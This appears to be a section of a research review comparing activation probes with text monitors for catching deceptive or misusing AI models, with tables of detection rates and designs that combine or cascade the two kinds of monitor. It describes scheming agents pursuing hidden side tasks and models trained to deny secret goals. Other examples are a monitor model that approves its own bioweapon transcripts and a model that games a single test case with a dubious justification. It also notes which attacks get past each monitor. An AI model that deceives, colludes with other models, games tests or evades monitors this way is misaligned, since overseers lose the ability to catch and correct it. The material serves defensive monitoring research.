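Suppose the probe's scores for honest and deceptive interactions follow bell curves of the same width. Flagging 1% of honest interactions puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The probe catches 60% of deceptive interactions there, so their average is 2.58 standard deviations above the honest average. Lowering the threshold to 2.06 flags 1.99% of honest interactions and 70% of deceptive ones. Of every 100 deceptive interactions, the probe originally missed 40, so the text monitor is worth adding only if it catches more than 10 of those, and it catches 20 if the two monitors' errors are independent.

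An either-fires rule also wastes information, since two scores that fall just short of their thresholds raise no alarm. If deceptive interactions tend to raise both scores, a weighted sum does better. The text monitor catches 50% at the 1% setting, so its two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. With independent errors, the best weighted sum has a separation of √(2.58² + 2.33²) = 3.47. The options compare as follows:

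| Rule | False alarms | Lies caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,000 | 60 |
| Probe alone, looser threshold | 19,900 | 70 |
| Either fires, text monitor catches nothing new | 19,900 | 60 |
| Either fires, independent errors | 19,900 | 80 |
| Weighted sum, independent errors | 19,900 | 92 |

Adding monitors' scores works less well when each monitor catches cases that the other barely detects. The two-stage domain filter for images therefore lets either stage reject an image, whereas CORE adds its two weakly correlated scores.

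### Text monitors compared with probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier comparisons. Probes did as well as text monitors or better on several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But methods that read a model's internals didn't improve the results of an AI agent that audits other models.

The paper's own probes had only slightly higher AUROC than the best monitors that read agents' actions. The probes scored 0.987 against 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 against 0.976 on BashArena, two sets of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a side task. Yet at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes' detection rate on one agent was 25 to 28 percentage points higher, as reported earlier. These figures are compatible because a 25-point lead that lasted from 0% to 4% false alarms and then vanished would add only 0.01 to AUROC. So most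 of the gain is at strict thresholds, where an operator would want it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't show the text monitors in that comparison the agents' reasoning, because they expect reasoning to become less informative in future models. Where reasoning is available and candid, it can be more useful to a monitor than activations. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and answers of their 13 models trained to deny a secret. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for their best probe. The test favored the text monitor, though, because the researchers kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed.

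The largest comparison concerns misuse instead of deception. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe to detect harmful hacking requests, and harmful help with them, in conversations with a model called Beam. The probe reads one layer of Beam at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation. They compared it with several language models, including Kimi K3, that read the same text. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then tested it on new ones:

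| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mostly at locating the harm. The two are nearly equal at identifying which conversations an operator should review at this setting. But at a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

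The 10.8% figure also looks worse than it is. In entirely harmless conversations, the probe flagged only 0.8% of passages. Most of its false alarms were on passages labeled harmless that came from harmful conversations, and many of those seemed harmful when the researchers read them.

Text monitors did better on isolated requests. At the strict setting, the probe flagged 2.0% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.13%. The probe caught more of the harmful requests (67.6% against 57.6%), but across false-alarm rates up to 10%, all three language models tested ranked requests better than the probe did.

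Language models produced the labels by reading the conversations, with several calls for each passage, so a sufficiently careful reader could have seen anything the probe learned from those labels. This experiment therefore isn't evidence that activations contain signs of misuse that the text lacks. The probe learned from about a million labeled passages to approximate that careful reading with little compute, while Kimi K3 got one call per passage and no special training.

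### A probe and a text classifier together

None of those comparisons tested a combination of monitors, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They studied jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained a linear probe on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and fine-tuned two smaller language models as text classifiers. They tested each monitor alone, as well as weighted averages of the scores from pairs of monitors, on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards.

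Every system had a threshold that refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, so this is the fair test described above. The probe alone nearly matched the larger text classifier. Averaging their scores let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, which takes more compute.

The likely reason is that the probe and the larger classifier made less similar mistakes. Their scores on the attacks had a lower rank correlation than the scores of the two text classifiers. Training data doesn't explain the difference, because all three learned from the same collection of exchanges, and the probe's labels even came from another text classifier.

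The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for the test, which makes the combinations look better than they should. But equal weights worked almost as well when combining the probe with the larger classifier, so the choice of weights probably accounts for little of the gain. A bigger uncertainty is whether the gain would carry over to deception. Someone who disguises a request as a riddle hides it from readers of the text, but the model has to work out the real request to answer. That leaves a signal, and a model that lies may not leave a comparable one.

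### Running the expensive monitor only when needed

Running a language model on every interaction is expensive, so developers often use a probe to decide which interactions the model should read. If the system raises an alarm only when both monitors flag an interaction, it catches less misbehavior but also raises fewer false alarms. With the thresholds in the first example and independent errors, the pair would catch 30 lies and raise about 100 false alarms.

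The text monitor never receives a lie that the probe fails to flag, so the probe needs a loose threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe that flags 10% of honest interactions also flags 90% of deceptive ones. The text monitor then reads only a tenth of the traffic, catching 45 lies and raising about 1,000 false alarms. On its own, with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1,000, it would catch 22 lies.

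Cunningham and colleagues built a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score was

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that ran a text classifier on everything. Some of that saving came from newer models and better engineering, but the version with the probe still used about an eighth as much compute as a two-stage system made only of text classifiers.

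There is less evidence that the combined system is also harder to break. People paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single text classifier. Those counts are too small to show which system is harder to break. The combined system's refusal rate was slightly higher than the single classifier's 0.038%.

### Long inputs and uncertain cases

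Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. The researchers estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

The main difficulty was prompt length. The probes were trained on short prompts and then tested on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. One probe that uses the highest scores instead missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

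The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest window. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model prompted to judge the same requests, failed on different inputs:

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
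|---|---|---|---|
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' detailed results, the selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the language model Flash. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Kramár and colleagues describe their probes as outperforming the language models, but these results don't support that for the selected probe.

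The two monitors fail on different inputs, so combining them should help. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts a prompt that scores below the lower one, flags a prompt that scores above the higher one, and sends anything in between to Flash. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a text classifier also reviews the probe's most confident alarms. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash.

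Other work supports using probes as a first stage. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it protected. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognize when a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models.

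A probe does very little arithmetic, but it can still slow the system down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same GPUs as Beam, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU fell by about 20%.

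### The case for activations and the case for text

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues for reading activations. It comes from FAR.AI, the research organization where Hollinsworth and colleagues work. The paper argues that a text monitor has to be both capable and trustworthy, and that achieving both may be hard. FAR.AI's researchers trained a model that judges the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always approves its own transcripts when they contain help with biological weapons, even though no label identifies them as its own.

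A weaker monitor may be easier to trust but easier to fool. In one demonstration, a model wrote code that worked only for the one test case it had been given, then added a dubious justification. A small language model monitoring it accepted the code, even though its instructions warned about that trick. A linear probe, by contrast, has no goals and can't be persuaded by an argument.

FAR.AI's other main point is that activations may reveal a lie that leaves no evidence in the text. Its researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user gives a password. These demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often the failures occur because the researchers built them deliberately.

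FAR.AI concedes that a probe can pick out the wrong feature, and that a text monitor may generalize better because it starts with a language model's broad knowledge. The Gemini results fit this. When attacks were rewritten as stories, Flash missed half as many as the selected probe did, even though Flash had not been trained on examples. Training a model against either kind of monitor can weaken that monitor.

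An operator can also point a text monitor at a different model, or give it a new policy by rewriting its instructions. Alfano and colleagues' probe works only on Beam and only for one policy on hacking, so changing either would require new training. A company that rents access to a closed model can't read its activations, but it can read the text, or run the transcripts through an open model and probe that one, as the *AgentDecept* researchers did with Gemini.
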